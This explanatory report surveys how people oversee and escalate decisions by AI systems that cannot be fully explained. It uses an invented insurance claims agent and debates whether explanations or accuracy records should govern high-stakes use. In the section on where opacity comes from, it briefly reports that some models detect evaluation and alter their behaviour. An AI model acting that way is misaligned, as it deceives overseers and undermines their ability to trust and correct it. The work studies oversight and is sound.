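# Human oversight and escalation for AI systems that cannot be fully explained

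## The basic ideas of opacity, explanation, oversight and escalation

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor it and intervene, usually while it runs, to keep its mistakes from doing harm. Escalation is one means of oversight, in which a case, or an action the system proposes, goes to someone with more authority or knowledge. Both become harder when nobody can fully explain why the system decided as it did, as is usual with large neural networks.

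In an invented example, an insurer settles household claims with an AI agent, a system that uses a language model to plan and carry out several steps through tools such as files, browsers and payment systems. A customer claims for a ceiling that came down after a pipe leaked. The agent reads the claim form, the photographs and the plumber's invoice, looks up the policy and the customer's earlier claims, and sends a letter of refusal. The claims manager who has to answer for that letter can read it and every document the agent read, but she cannot find the reason the agent refused this claim when it paid a similar one the week before.

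The policy excludes slow leaks and the invoice mentions corrosion, so it's a fair guess, though only a guess, that the agent connected the two. This is *partial opacity*, in which the people responsible for a decision can know some of the reasons for it, but not all.

### Where the opacity comes from

Her trouble could have several different causes. Jenna Burrell distinguished three of them in 2016, and later writers on machine learning have built on her list. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a work on AI in medicine, lists Burrell's three forms of opacity as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch.

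Concealment is the simplest kind of opacity. The firm that sold the agent to the insurer may treat its workings as a trade secret. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial statistical tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the tool's method. It allowed courts to go on using the tool, but required written warnings about its limits and barred judges from letting the score determine a sentence. Rost argues that anyone with statistical training could assess the method if the developer gave them access. Disclosure would remove this kind of opacity, though *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) cautions that secrecy can be hard to undo and sometimes should not be undone. An insurer, for example, has a decent reason not to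 publish its fraud checks.

Technical illiteracy is a gap in the user's training. Even if the vendor handed over everything, the claims manager could not read the files without an engineer's help or a plain-language explanation. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out another practical obstacle. Someone who can understand each part of a model may still be unable to examine the whole, because it has too many parts and developers may retrain it within weeks or months, before a full review could finish. Wood and Rebera call such a system opaque *in practice*. A system is opaque *in principle* when no human, including its developers, can understand it.

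Cognitive mismatch occurs when a model's mathematics does not meet what Burrell calls "the demands of human-scale reasoning". A neural network learns by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights until its outputs fit the training data. The resulting calculation uses all those weights at once and need not break down into steps that a claims manager would recognise as reasons.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys had already given a more exact account in 2009, writing about computer simulations. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* discusses Humphreys's two definitions. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a knower X at a time *t* if X does not know every epistemically relevant element of the process at *t*. Roughly, an element is relevant if it bears on whether the output is justified. A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X could never know all of those elements,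 given the kind of creature X is.

Opacity is relative to a person and a time, so the same refusal can be more opaque to the claims manager than to the vendor's engineers, and less opaque to her next month than today. The first definition is also very strict, because one missing element is enough to make a process opaque. Almost any complicated process is opaque by that standard, which is why San Pedro argues that a yes-or-no verdict leaves out much that matters and that opacity comes in degrees. People can often reduce opacity, but if a process is essentially opaque, they can get closer to full knowledge of it without ever reaching it. Wood and Rebera consider core aspects of how virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets work to be essentially opaque, but allow that small models may be transparent.

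The causes of opacity also combine. Disclosure removes the secrecy, but the manager still can't read the files, and an engineer who reads them for her then runs into the mismatch. Rost adds that some recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, so even full access to their weights and training logs does not remove the opacity.

### What an explanation explains

In this report, an explanation is an account of why a system gave one output rather than another, meant for someone who must use it. People who ask for an explanation may want any of three things, and supplying the wrong one causes much confusion.

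People who ask for an explanation may want to understand the model or one of its outputs. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2026) call an explanation of the model *global* and an explanation of one output *individual*. A global explanation describes overall behaviour, such as which facts about a claim usually carry most weight, and belongs in a handbook. An individual explanation covers why a particular claim, with its particular documents, led to a refusal, which even a good handbook doesn't answer.

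Or they may want an explanation of the final decision, which is the insurer's. That explanation includes the clause in the policy, the facts about the pipe, and the manager's reasons for letting the letter stand. It can differ from the explanation of the agent's output. Suppose the agent refused the claim largely because of the customer's postcode, but the exclusion for slow leaks would have justified a refusal anyway. The insurer could defend its decision in good faith even though its agent had a serious fault. Conversely, a complete account of the computation would show what caused the refusal without showing that the refusal was right.

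The agent's refusal came at the end of a series of searches, readings and intermediate conclusions, any of which could have gone wrong. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) divides what a user wants to know into cause (why did I get this result?), process (how did the agent arrive at it?) and impact (what does it mean for me?). It notes that most existing explanation methods were designed for models that turn a single input into a single output, and that they cover only isolated steps of an agent's work.

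An explanation does not have to be complete. Nahar and colleagues observe that a doctor's explanation of a diagnosis is partial, approximate and fitted to what the patient needs. The more serious defect is a lack of *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. An unfaithful explanation can be wrong even if it is clear and relevant.

The main kinds of explanation differ a good deal on this point:

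- An *interpretable model* is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. The insurer might score claims by a short rule (two points if the policy is under three months old, three if the invoice predates the leak, refuse at five), and then the rule is its own explanation.
- A *feature attribution* divides the credit for one output among the inputs. It might show that the invoice counted heavily towards the refusal and the photographs hardly at all. SHAP is a widely used method of this kind.
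- A *counterfactual* names a change in the inputs that would have changed the output: had the invoice not mentioned corrosion, the agent would have paid.
- A *narrative rationale* gives reasons in ordinary prose, such as "the damage arose gradually and the policy excludes gradual damage".
- A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. Some writers also use the name for accounts that a model gives afterwards, which are better classed as rationales.
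- An *action log* records what the agent did: which files it opened, what it searched for, what each tool returned.

Attributions, counterfactuals and most rationales are *post-hoc* explanations. A separate method, or the model itself, produces them after the output, and they may not match the actual computation. The short scoring rule avoids this problem because it is the computation. A chain of thought comes before the action but may not be its cause. An action log can be accurate and still contain no reasons. The claims manager could see from the log that the agent looked up the customer's earlier claims, but not how the agent used them.

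### Overseeing a system one cannot fully explain

The manager, then, must supervise a system whose reasons she only partly knows. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a July report from the research institute Data & Society, gives four conditions for effective oversight of agents.

*Knowledge* means having a realistic picture of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. The manager should know, for example, that it misreads handwritten invoices. *Observation* means that she can see and interpret the agent's work, including its intermediate steps, its assumptions and the information it retrieved. *Control* means that she can direct that work by restricting the agent's tools and data, requiring confirmation for certain actions and forbidding others. *Intervention* means that she can pause the agent, redirect it, undo what it did or shut it down soon enough to make a difference.

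Passi and Singh say that intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control, because a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. In the agent systems they observed, the builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what happened.

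A week-long seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Dagstuhl in Germany produced a different list. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report that effective oversight depends on epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access covers roughly what Passi and Singh mean by knowledge and observation, and causal power covers control and the means of intervening. The other two concern the overseer herself. They matter because a manager whose bonus depends on closing claims quickly could know the agent well, see its work and have the power to stop it, and still approve its refusals without checking them properly.

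Oversight can happen before, during or after an action. Under *approval before each action*, often called a human in the loop, the agent cannot send the refusal letter until the manager signs it. Under *monitoring with the power to stop*, or a human on the loop, the agent sends letters without waiting for her signature, but she watches and can stop it. Under *review afterwards*, she examines all or a sample of the finished cases and corrects what she can.

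The choice between approval, monitoring and review depends on how fast the agent works and whether anyone can undo its actions. Approval stops a bad letter from going out, but if the manager has to read everything, the insurer loses much of the benefit of using the agent. Monitoring spares her from reading everything, but she has to be able to react in time, and Wood and Rebera give high-frequency trading as a case where no human can. Review leaves time for thought. It suits a refusal, which the insurer can withdraw, better than a payment to a fraudster who has since emptied the account. But until the insurer withdraws the refusal, the customer is left without a ceiling.

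Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained at the Dagstuhl seminar that the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires high-risk systems to be overseen during use by someone who can stop the system or override its output. Reviewing the output afterwards would not be enough on its own to meet that requirement.

Some of the most useful oversight work happens before the agent starts. Passi and Singh use the term *steering* for setting the agent's limits and giving it guidance at this stage. The insurer could let the agent pay small claims by itself but never refuse a claim. When the agent's reasons are hard to understand, such limits are attractive largely because people can set them without knowing those reasons.

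The harm an agent's opacity can cause also depends on how much freedom the agent has. Wood and Rebera imagine an opaque system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If it only advises a guard, the guard checks the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. If it is part of a weapon that selects and engages targets, possibly out of radio range, there may be nobody who can stop the mistake. They also warn against relying on the guard's mere presence, since a person in or on the loop may understand the system poorly, be unable to follow every step, or be subject to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

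### Escalation, deferral and appeal

Escalation brings the right files to the manager when she can't read them all. It can be triggered by a fixed rule (such as one that sends her every claim above a certain sum), a second program that checks the first, a colleague who has doubts, or the agent itself.

*Deferral* is narrower than escalation. It is the system's own choice to leave a decision to a person, typically because it is unsure. The two often occur together, but not always. An agent may be confident about a large claim that the insurer's rules require a person to review anyway, which is escalation without deferral. An agent may also defer by placing a claim in a queue that nobody reads, so the claim never reaches a person. The term *escalation path* therefore covers the whole arrangement, from the trigger to what happens if nobody answers.

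The Dagstuhl participants considered an example in which one person remotely oversees a fleet of automated vehicles without watching them continuously. The vehicles themselves make the decisions that cannot wait, and they escalate critical situations to the overseer, who may be busy with something else. The group thought each request should include the vehicle's location, the reason for the request and the possible courses of action. With only an alarm, the overseer would have to work out the situation from a distance while the vehicle waits.

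In an *appeal*, the person affected by a decision contests it, normally after the fact, and asks someone to examine it again. Escalation can miss a confident mistake because it depends on a person, a rule or a system noticing that a case is doubtful. The refused customer may notice the mistake at once, but she can appeal only if she knows that there is something to appeal against and where to take it. Nahar and colleagues therefore count telling people that a model is in use, and whether they can appeal, as part of explaining a system. She also has little basis for an appeal without some account of the reasons for the decision. Rost notes that defendants scored by COMPAS cannot inspect the tool or contest its inputs, and have only the general right to appeal to a higher court. An insurer also cannot rely on its customers to find errors, because many people with a good case will accept the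 refusal letter.

### Four views, and what divides them

Views on partial opacity fall into four broad groups. Some people hold that when the stakes are high, institutions should use only systems whose decisions they can explain. Others hold that good test evidence of how often a system is right matters more than an explanation of how it works. A more practical group accepts some opacity and focuses on designing ways to escalate doubtful or dangerous cases to a person. Sceptics doubt that human reviewers can help much, because reviewers often lack the time, information or authority to disagree.

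Much of this disagreement is about facts. Demanding explanations is reasonable only if faithful ones are available for the systems in question, so it matters how much of a decision anyone can explain today. It also matters whether explanations help overseers catch mistakes, because a smooth rationale that made the claims manager more willing to sign would be worse than none. Those who rely on escalation need to know when a system should hand over a case and whether it can detect such cases. Another question is who has the authority to decide what explanation is enough: the engineers who built the agent, the manager who answers for it, a regulator, or the customer with the fallen ceiling. Whichever view the insurer takes, it will eventually find that a refusal was wrong and have to correct an agent it only partly understands.

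## Whether a system that cannot be explained may be used for high-stakes decisions

The insurer could decide not to use its claims agent, since nobody can fully explain why it refuses a claim. Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued over whether institutions should reject such systems, mostly for decisions more serious than a claim for a fallen ceiling, such as bail, cancer diagnosis, credit and dismissal from a job. They mainly disagree about whether these decisions require explanations or whether a good enough record of being right is sufficient.

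### Why explanation might be a requirement

The most practical argument for requiring explanations comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin objects to the habit of building an opaque model and then a second model to explain it. She argues that such explanations are unreliable and that an interpretable model usually performs just as well, so an institution that can have the interpretable model should use it.

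The first premise is partly a matter of logic. A perfectly faithful explanation would reproduce everything the opaque model computes, making the opaque model unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a judge cannot tell which kind of case she is deciding.

Even a model that closely reproduces a system's outputs can be misleading as an explanation, because the two may reach those outputs in different ways. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the scores of COMPAS, the reoffending tool in the *Loomis* case. Race mattered in the linear model, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin thinks this was a mistake. COMPAS seems not to be linear, and it may use no information about race beyond what age and criminal record carry.

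Other explanations are accurate but leave out nearly everything. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that an image classifier relied on. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

Her main example for the second premise is again COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about a defendant. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of if-then rules, produced an alternative with only three rules. These rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

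CORELS keeps its lists short by putting a price on length. It looks for the list that minimises

*share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules*

where λ is the price of one rule. With λ at 0.01, a further rule earns its place only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point.

A short list also leaves less room for data-entry errors. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error. With 130 independent entries, the figure is about 73%. A judge who can read the whole model can see what it omits. COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

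Her work on failures in New York City's electrical grid supports this. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Because the team could read the models, they found faults in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Correcting those made a much bigger difference than the choice of algorithm.

Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require the seller of an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both versions allow an opaque model that performs better than the interpretable ones. Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes task that needed an opaque model, despite having worked on many in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

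Most of this evidence concerns structured data, that is, tables whose columns have a plain meaning, such as age or number of arrests. The insurer's agent reads photographs and plumbers' invoices, which no three-rule list can do. The insurer could have the agent extract the facts and then use a short list of rules to decide whether to pay. That would make the last step clear, but the manager would still have to trust the agent's reading of the word "corrosion".

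Even if the opaque system and the short list were equally accurate, a person disadvantaged by the opaque system's decision could still have a complaint. Vredenburgh (2022) tries to identify that complaint in *The Right to Explanation*. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model for finding poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why.

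On Vredenburgh's account, a right is a constraint on people in power that meets three conditions. It protects an important and widespread interest against a real threat, it does so better than the alternatives, and it imposes no burden that anyone could reasonably reject. The interest here is *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to have a say in the rules one lives under, to plan one's conduct by them, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. A teacher who doesn't know how a model scores her can't teach to its standard or show that her score is wrong.

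Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations as well as evidence of unfair treatment, even though the evidence is easier to supply. She gives the case of Kyle Behm, who in 2012 and 2013 applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. That was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint, but most applicants don't have such help. Someone who learns that she was turned down for a job because of her credit score may not realise that the employer took it as a sign of trustworthiness, so she won't think to object that it is a poor one.

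Vredenburgh thinks people have a right to know the main rules, the reasons for those rules, and general facts about what tends to produce the result they want, and to have a free expert help them use this information. Vredenburgh does not require a trace of the computation. When the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or distributes entitlements, the right rules out any opaque procedure that leaves people no chance to learn how to comply. For benefits, more abstract explanations are enough. A payout on a policy that the customer has paid for looks more like an entitlement, so the insurer would probably face the stricter standard.

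Vredenburgh would let an institution decide with a complex algorithm and explain its decisions with a simpler model that approximates it, a practice Rudin opposes. Vredenburgh agrees that false explanations are useless or harmful to the people who rely on them. Her proposal therefore depends on the approximation being close enough, which argument alone cannot settle. *No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) objects to the proposal on different grounds, arguing that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

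Vredenburgh's right belongs to the individual. For Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the duty to explain is owed first to the political community. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who use AI to set, apply and enforce the norms of an institution are governing others.
2. When the stakes are high, governing power needs more than good results. Those who hold it must use it by proper procedures and have the right to hold it.
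3. Power meets those standards only if reasonably competent members of the community can find out that it does.
4. They can find that out only if the powerful are able to explain how they decide.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. To support it, Lazar imagines a town that chooses a hundred litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger orders someone to pick up a bottle but cannot prove that he is a constable. Lazar thinks the town tried to give him authority and failed, because part of having authority is that other people can know you have it.

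Lazar concludes that officials must be able to show on demand which rules and evidence they used, whether they treated like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the result, and who authorised whom. On this view, officials don't have to explain every decision in advance, and citizens don't need an account of a neural network's inner workings.

His example is Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that sent thousands of demands to repay welfare benefits. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned money in months when they had no work. Vredenburgh points out that once campaigners had publicised this method, people could correct their notices without a separate explanation of each one.

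In that case, disclosure was enough. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) also treats opacity as a defect in legitimacy, but it allows "credible substitutes" for reasons and does not require anyone to analyze every output in detail.

### Why a record of being right might be enough

The best-known argument for allowing such systems comes from medicine. London (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors have often used effective treatments without knowing why they worked. Doctors also have a duty to protect patients from avoidable harm, and a less accurate system leaves more disease undiagnosed and sends more people for needless tests. London concludes that it is "unwarranted" to put explainability ahead of accuracy where medicine doesn't understand the underlying causes. He doesn't extend this conclusion to fields where the causes are well understood,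 or where the standard is a written rule such as a policy exclusion.

London also writes, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, that professionals routinely overrate their own ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods, despite robust evidence to the contrary. A hospital that turns down an opaque system may therefore be relying on a doctor who is less accurate than the system and overconfident in her own judgment.

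Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend *computational reliabilism*, a version of reliabilism for computers. Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if the process behind it yields true beliefs most of the time, even if the believer can't say why it does. On their view, a doctor may trust the chemotherapy dose that an AI system recommends because the system is reliable. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) quotes them as saying that the theory "makes no attempts to solve" opacity.

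A good test score doesn't make a system reliable in their sense. Durán's later definition (2024) requires people to specify, code, use and maintain the algorithm with the help of *reliability indicators*. He draws these from formal methods (mathematical checks on a program), algorithmic metrics such as accuracy, the competence of experts, cultures of research, and other scientific work.

Buijsman illustrates the difference with a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The system might do well on a technical test, but it would still fail because experts have no reason to think that the shape of a face indicates criminality.

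Krishnan (2020) works in a more piecemeal way, taking the purposes that explanations are supposed to serve and looking for something else to serve each of them:

- *Justifying a belief in the output.* Reliability does this, as it does for Durán and Jongsma.
- *Finding discrimination.* An auditor can compare outcomes across groups, and engineers can correct a bias without understanding the model that produced it.
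- *Reconciling the output with a person's own judgement.* It is enough to know which features the system took into account.

The answer on discrimination is good but limited. An insurer can compare refusal rates by postcode without knowing its agent's reasons. Kyle Behm could not have made such a comparison, because an applicant sees only his own rejections. The method therefore serves auditors and regulators better than it serves the people they protect. The answer on reconciliation looks weaker, since Buijsman notes that lists of important features have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments.

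A further argument appeals to consistency between people and machines. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) asked whether critics hold machines to a stricter standard of transparency than people. Lazar answers a version of the argument in which nobody really knows why a person made a decision, and the reasons people give are often rationalisations. On this view, a society that accepts this in judges and doctors should also accept it in software.

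Lazar replies that institutions usually ask what procedure an official followed, what evidence she used and what rationale she gave, rather than what her innermost motives were. A claims handler can answer these questions without special insight into her own mind. Buijsman adds that even an imperfect explanation gives colleagues something to examine and reject. Vredenburgh argues that the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, because software tools can easily produce explanations of algorithms.

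The charge of a double standard is fair against anyone who wants a full account of a neural network's computation but accepts a two-sentence explanation from a doctor. It is weak against someone who wants reasons that another person can check in both cases. If the doctor's explanation turns out not to match how she decided, that is also a reason to check doctors more carefully.

### What a test record shows when conditions change

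Tests show that a system was right about the cases tested. The more similar a new case is to those, the stronger the evidence that the system will be right about it too.

Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays, studied by Zech and colleagues, that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some of the images. The word refers to the type of X-ray machine, not to anything in the patient's body. In a hospital where patients X-rayed on portable machines are more often ill, a network could score well by using this shortcut. Testing it on images from the same machines would not reveal the problem, and its accuracy could fall sharply when the hospital bought new ones.

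Computational reliabilists can reply that they count expert knowledge as an indicator of reliability, and any radiologist would say that a printed label is not a sign of disease. But she could raise that objection only after someone had discovered that the network was using the label. Experts can object to the criminality scores knowing only that the system looks at faces, whereas with the X-rays someone has to know what the system uses in the image, which is already part of an explanation. This broader notion of reliability makes the theory more plausible than relying on test scores alone, but it also seems to bring back some need for explanation.

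Testing on X-rays from other hospitals could also expose the shortcut without anyone looking inside the network. And a developer who has to investigate a model before release has a smaller task than a doctor who must explain every diagnosis. The X-ray case therefore supports requiring wide and repeated testing, with some inspection by people who know the field, but it doesn't show that each patient needs a separate explanation.

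Wider testing can still miss conditions that nobody foresaw. During the 2018 California wildfires, a proprietary model that Google used to report air quality rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities, although other models showed dangerous pollution and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin doubts that the public will ever learn what went wrong. People may also be slow to notice when a system becomes less accurate. In an experiment by Spatola (2024) that Buijsman cites, participants whose chatbot gave only answers relied on it just as much after its accuracy dropped.

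Some decisions have no reliable record of accuracy. If a judge detains a defendant because an algorithm predicts another arrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. Lazar uses this case to answer London. He says medicine has three features that make opacity easier to accept: trials can check whether a treatment works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. The medical example therefore gives little support for using opaque systems where these features are missing.

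The insurer does poorly on that test. It can audit the claims its agent paid, but many customers accept a wrongful refusal, so an accuracy figure for refusals may rest on the few that someone checked. The insurer also saves money whenever a customer gives up, so customers have less reason than patients to trust its good faith.

Lazar also objects more generally that London's argument would excuse too much. A wise and kindly dictator might produce excellent results, and his subjects would still have good reason to get rid of him. This example will persuade only readers who already care about more than results. London could answer that choosing between two medical treatments is different from choosing a form of government.

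### What a strict demand would cost

An example with invented numbers illustrates London's concern. Suppose 100 of the people screened in a programme have a dangerous disease. An opaque system finds 92 of them, and the best interpretable model finds 86. If the hospital insists on the interpretable model, it misses six more people, and a clear explanation of the scoring rule will not console them.

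None of the three defenders of explanation would clearly require the hospital to do this. Rudin's mandate applies only when the interpretable model performs as well as the opaque one. Vredenburgh says that ruling out all complex procedures would sacrifice too much, and Lazar could accept the opaque model if the hospital can explain how it chose, tested and supervises it. On the other side, Durán and Jongsma don't consider a high score alone enough to make a model reliable, so the two sides are closer on this case than their slogans suggest.

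They still disagree about how often such a gap exists and what to do when it does. Buijsman cites several empirical studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but the hospital can infer little about its own two models from a general tendency. Rudin's weaker mandate is attractive here because it would quantify the gap. If the hospital knows that the explainable model would miss six more cases in a hundred, it can debate whether explanations justify that loss. Without the comparison, it may be giving up explanations with no gain in accuracy.

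Vredenburgh's test of what nobody could reasonably reject also gives different results in different fields. In the screening programme, the six people have a much more serious complaint than patients who merely don't know how the system reads a scan. In the Washington schools, a good teacher who lost her job through an error she had no way of finding may have the most serious complaint.

### Accurate systems and accurate decisions

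To challenge the defenders of reliability, Buijsman supposes, as they do, that only outcomes matter. He compares this idea with what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. On that view, a criminal trial is a just procedure if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough.

But the procedure is the whole trial, just as a medical decision includes the doctor as well as the software. In high-stakes work, the system usually advises a person who then decides, so what matters for the patient is how often that person decides correctly.

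A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. Take a yes-or-no decision. Let *a* be the share of cases that the system gets right, *f* the share of those in which the reviewer follows it, and *c* the share of its errors that she overrules. Then:

*accuracy of the final decisions = a × f + (1 − a) × c*

A less accurate system can lead to better decisions if it is easier to check, as some invented figures show. Suppose an opaque system is right 90% of the time. The reviewer can't tell when to believe it, so she follows it in 85% of the cases where it is right and overrules 20% of its errors. Her decisions are right 78.5% of the time. Suppose a second system is right only 86% of the time but is easier to check, so she follows it in 95% of the cases where it is right and overrules half its errors. Her decisions are now right 88.7% of the time. Dell'Acqua (2022) found a similar effect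 in professional recruiters, who did worse with an AI adviser that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort with the more accurate one.

It is doubtful that an explanation would help the reviewer. Buijsman concedes that the usual explanation methods have made little or no difference in experiments. He argues that these methods failed to explain anything, which could look like a way of protecting his theory from the evidence. But he has some independent support, because participants in those studies also got no better at predicting what the system would do, as they should have if they had really understood it. His claim therefore concerns better explanations than most systems come with, and he admits that the direct evidence for it is limited.

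His other argument concerns mistakes that people discover later. To contest a decision, a person needs to see the data if the error is there, or the reasoning if the error is in how the data were used. The customer with the fallen ceiling may accept every fact in her file, including the corrosion, and still deny that the leak was slow. If nobody can tell her whether the refusal depended on that inference, she has nothing definite to argue against.

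To get around this, Henin and Le Métayer (2021) suggest that the person propose a different decision boundary and test it against the system's own. Buijsman thinks this would be hard with an opaque system because nobody is sure where its boundary lies.

Opacity also makes it harder for the developer to learn from a mistake. When Tesla's driving software took a full moon for an orange traffic light, the reason was easy to guess, but the causes of subtler errors are not obvious. Buijsman grants that it may be "wishful thinking" to expect explanations to lead to precise repairs, because engineers still have few ways of changing a neural network besides retraining it.

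He does not think general transparency makes up for the lack of an explanation. An insurer can publish its agent's goals, how often it makes mistakes and how staff supervise it. Customers could use that information to protest against the agent as a whole, but it wouldn't help an individual customer show that the agent was wrong about her pipe.

Many people who work on AI in organisations share his doubt that a human overseer can make up for missing explanations. In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 30 experts whether they agreed that "effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems." *AI Explainability* reports that 77% of them, or about 23 people, disagreed or strongly disagreed. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank warned that without insight into how a system reaches its conclusions, the human becomes a rubber stamp. Linda Leopold of H&M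 Group said that effective oversight relies on explainability.

Other panelists stressed the limits of explainability. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called it "a fallacy" because she thinks AI systems now rival the human brain in complexity. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute thinks that overseers need explanations, but that sometimes none are available, and strong oversight and expertise in the field must then make up for the lack.

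The vote can't show that explanations improve oversight, because it only records opinions. It does show that few of these experts think having a human reviewer removes the need for explanations. For an insurer that already has a system nobody can explain, Škopac's remark is more useful, as is the article's recommendation to compare how often reviewers reject the system's outputs in practice with how often they did in testing. A sharp fall in the rejection rate could mean that reviewers have stopped checking the outputs.

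### Giving opaque systems a different job

Buijsman proposes asking for an explanation of the final decision rather than of the system. If a system outputs "refuse" and a person signs off on it, her decision is no easier to explain than the output. He would therefore keep opaque systems out of roles where their output has the same or nearly the same content as the decision. He gives three examples of roles he considers acceptable.

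Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe an AI system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system suggests hypotheses to consider and further tests that would reduce the uncertainty, rather than predicting whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor then makes a diagnosis from test results that she knows how to interpret, and she can explain the diagnosis without mentioning the AI.

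The system still influences which evidence the doctor has. If it fails to suggest the right test and she doesn't think of it either, she may give a clear explanation of a wrong diagnosis. Buijsman recognizes part of this problem and says his argument assumes doctors will remain good at choosing tests themselves.

The second example is breast-cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each scan. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) tested replacing one of them with an AI system. The radiologist and the system worked independently, and a warning from either led to further examination. This saved a great deal of work and found more cancers than two radiologists did. The radiologist formed her opinion before seeing the system's result, so she couldn't defer to it. A woman recalled only because the system flagged her scan may get no reason for the recall, and false alarms do harm, but the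 diagnosis depends on the later tests.

The third comes from another 2019 article by Zerilli and colleagues, and it fits the insurer almost exactly. A health insurer uses an AI system to score its claims. The insurer automatically pays claims that score above a threshold and checks a portion of them to make sure the system stays accurate. The rest go to employees, who are told only that the cases are complicated and evaluate them without the AI's help. They approve a sizable portion. An employee has therefore examined every rejected claim and can explain why it was rejected.

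With this arrangement, the claims manager would no longer have to defend a refusal she couldn't explain. Her staff would have more work, because they would have to assess every doubtful claim from scratch, and the insurer would lose some money on claims the agent should not have paid.

The agent might still pay claims from some postcodes at once and send similar claims from others to the slow queue. A person would have a sound reason for every refusal, but some customers would wait weeks longer than others for payment. The insurer could not detect this pattern from individual explanations. It could do so using Krishnan's method of comparing outcomes across groups, provided that it counted delays as well as refusals.

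Buijsman acknowledges that his argument from outcomes won't cover every case. If an opaque system leads to better final decisions than any explainable alternative, even after allowing for reviewers who misuse it and mistakes that are hard to correct, someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to object to it. Any objection would have to rest on Vredenburgh's concern for the individual or Lazar's concern for the community.

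His three examples also each have a clear point at which a person takes over and decides afresh, and agents often lack one. The household insurer's agent makes dozens of small choices before anything reaches the manager, such as which documents to open, which earlier claims to compare, and which sentence of an invoice to take seriously. She can't make all of those choices again without doing the agent's whole job.

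## The case for accepting some opacity and designing escalation paths

On the middle view, the claims manager can judge the refusal without examining the calculation behind it. She needs to know whether the insurer's rules let the agent send such a letter, whether the insurer can withdraw it, and whether the evidence in the file supports it.

If the rules do let the agent refuse claims, the insurer can still withdraw the letter, but gathering the evidence takes more work. The manager opens the invoice, finds the word "corrosion" and phones the plumber, who tells her that the pipe had been rusting for years but burst in one night. The policy excludes slow leaks, not old pipes, so she withdraws the refusal. She can pay this customer without knowing whether the agent confused the two or had some other reason.

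The argument depends on the difference between what caused a decision and what makes it right. People can examine the policy and the pipe, so the manager can often catch an error without finding what caused it.

The same idea appears in software security. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes a control layer that sits between a company's agents and its systems. One part of the layer, or "plane", checks what an agent plans to do against what it may do, and four others carry out the verdict on the network, on user identities, on devices and on data. When one party delegates work to another, it can pass on only part of its own authority. The last agent in a chain of *n* parties therefore has

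*authority = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ*

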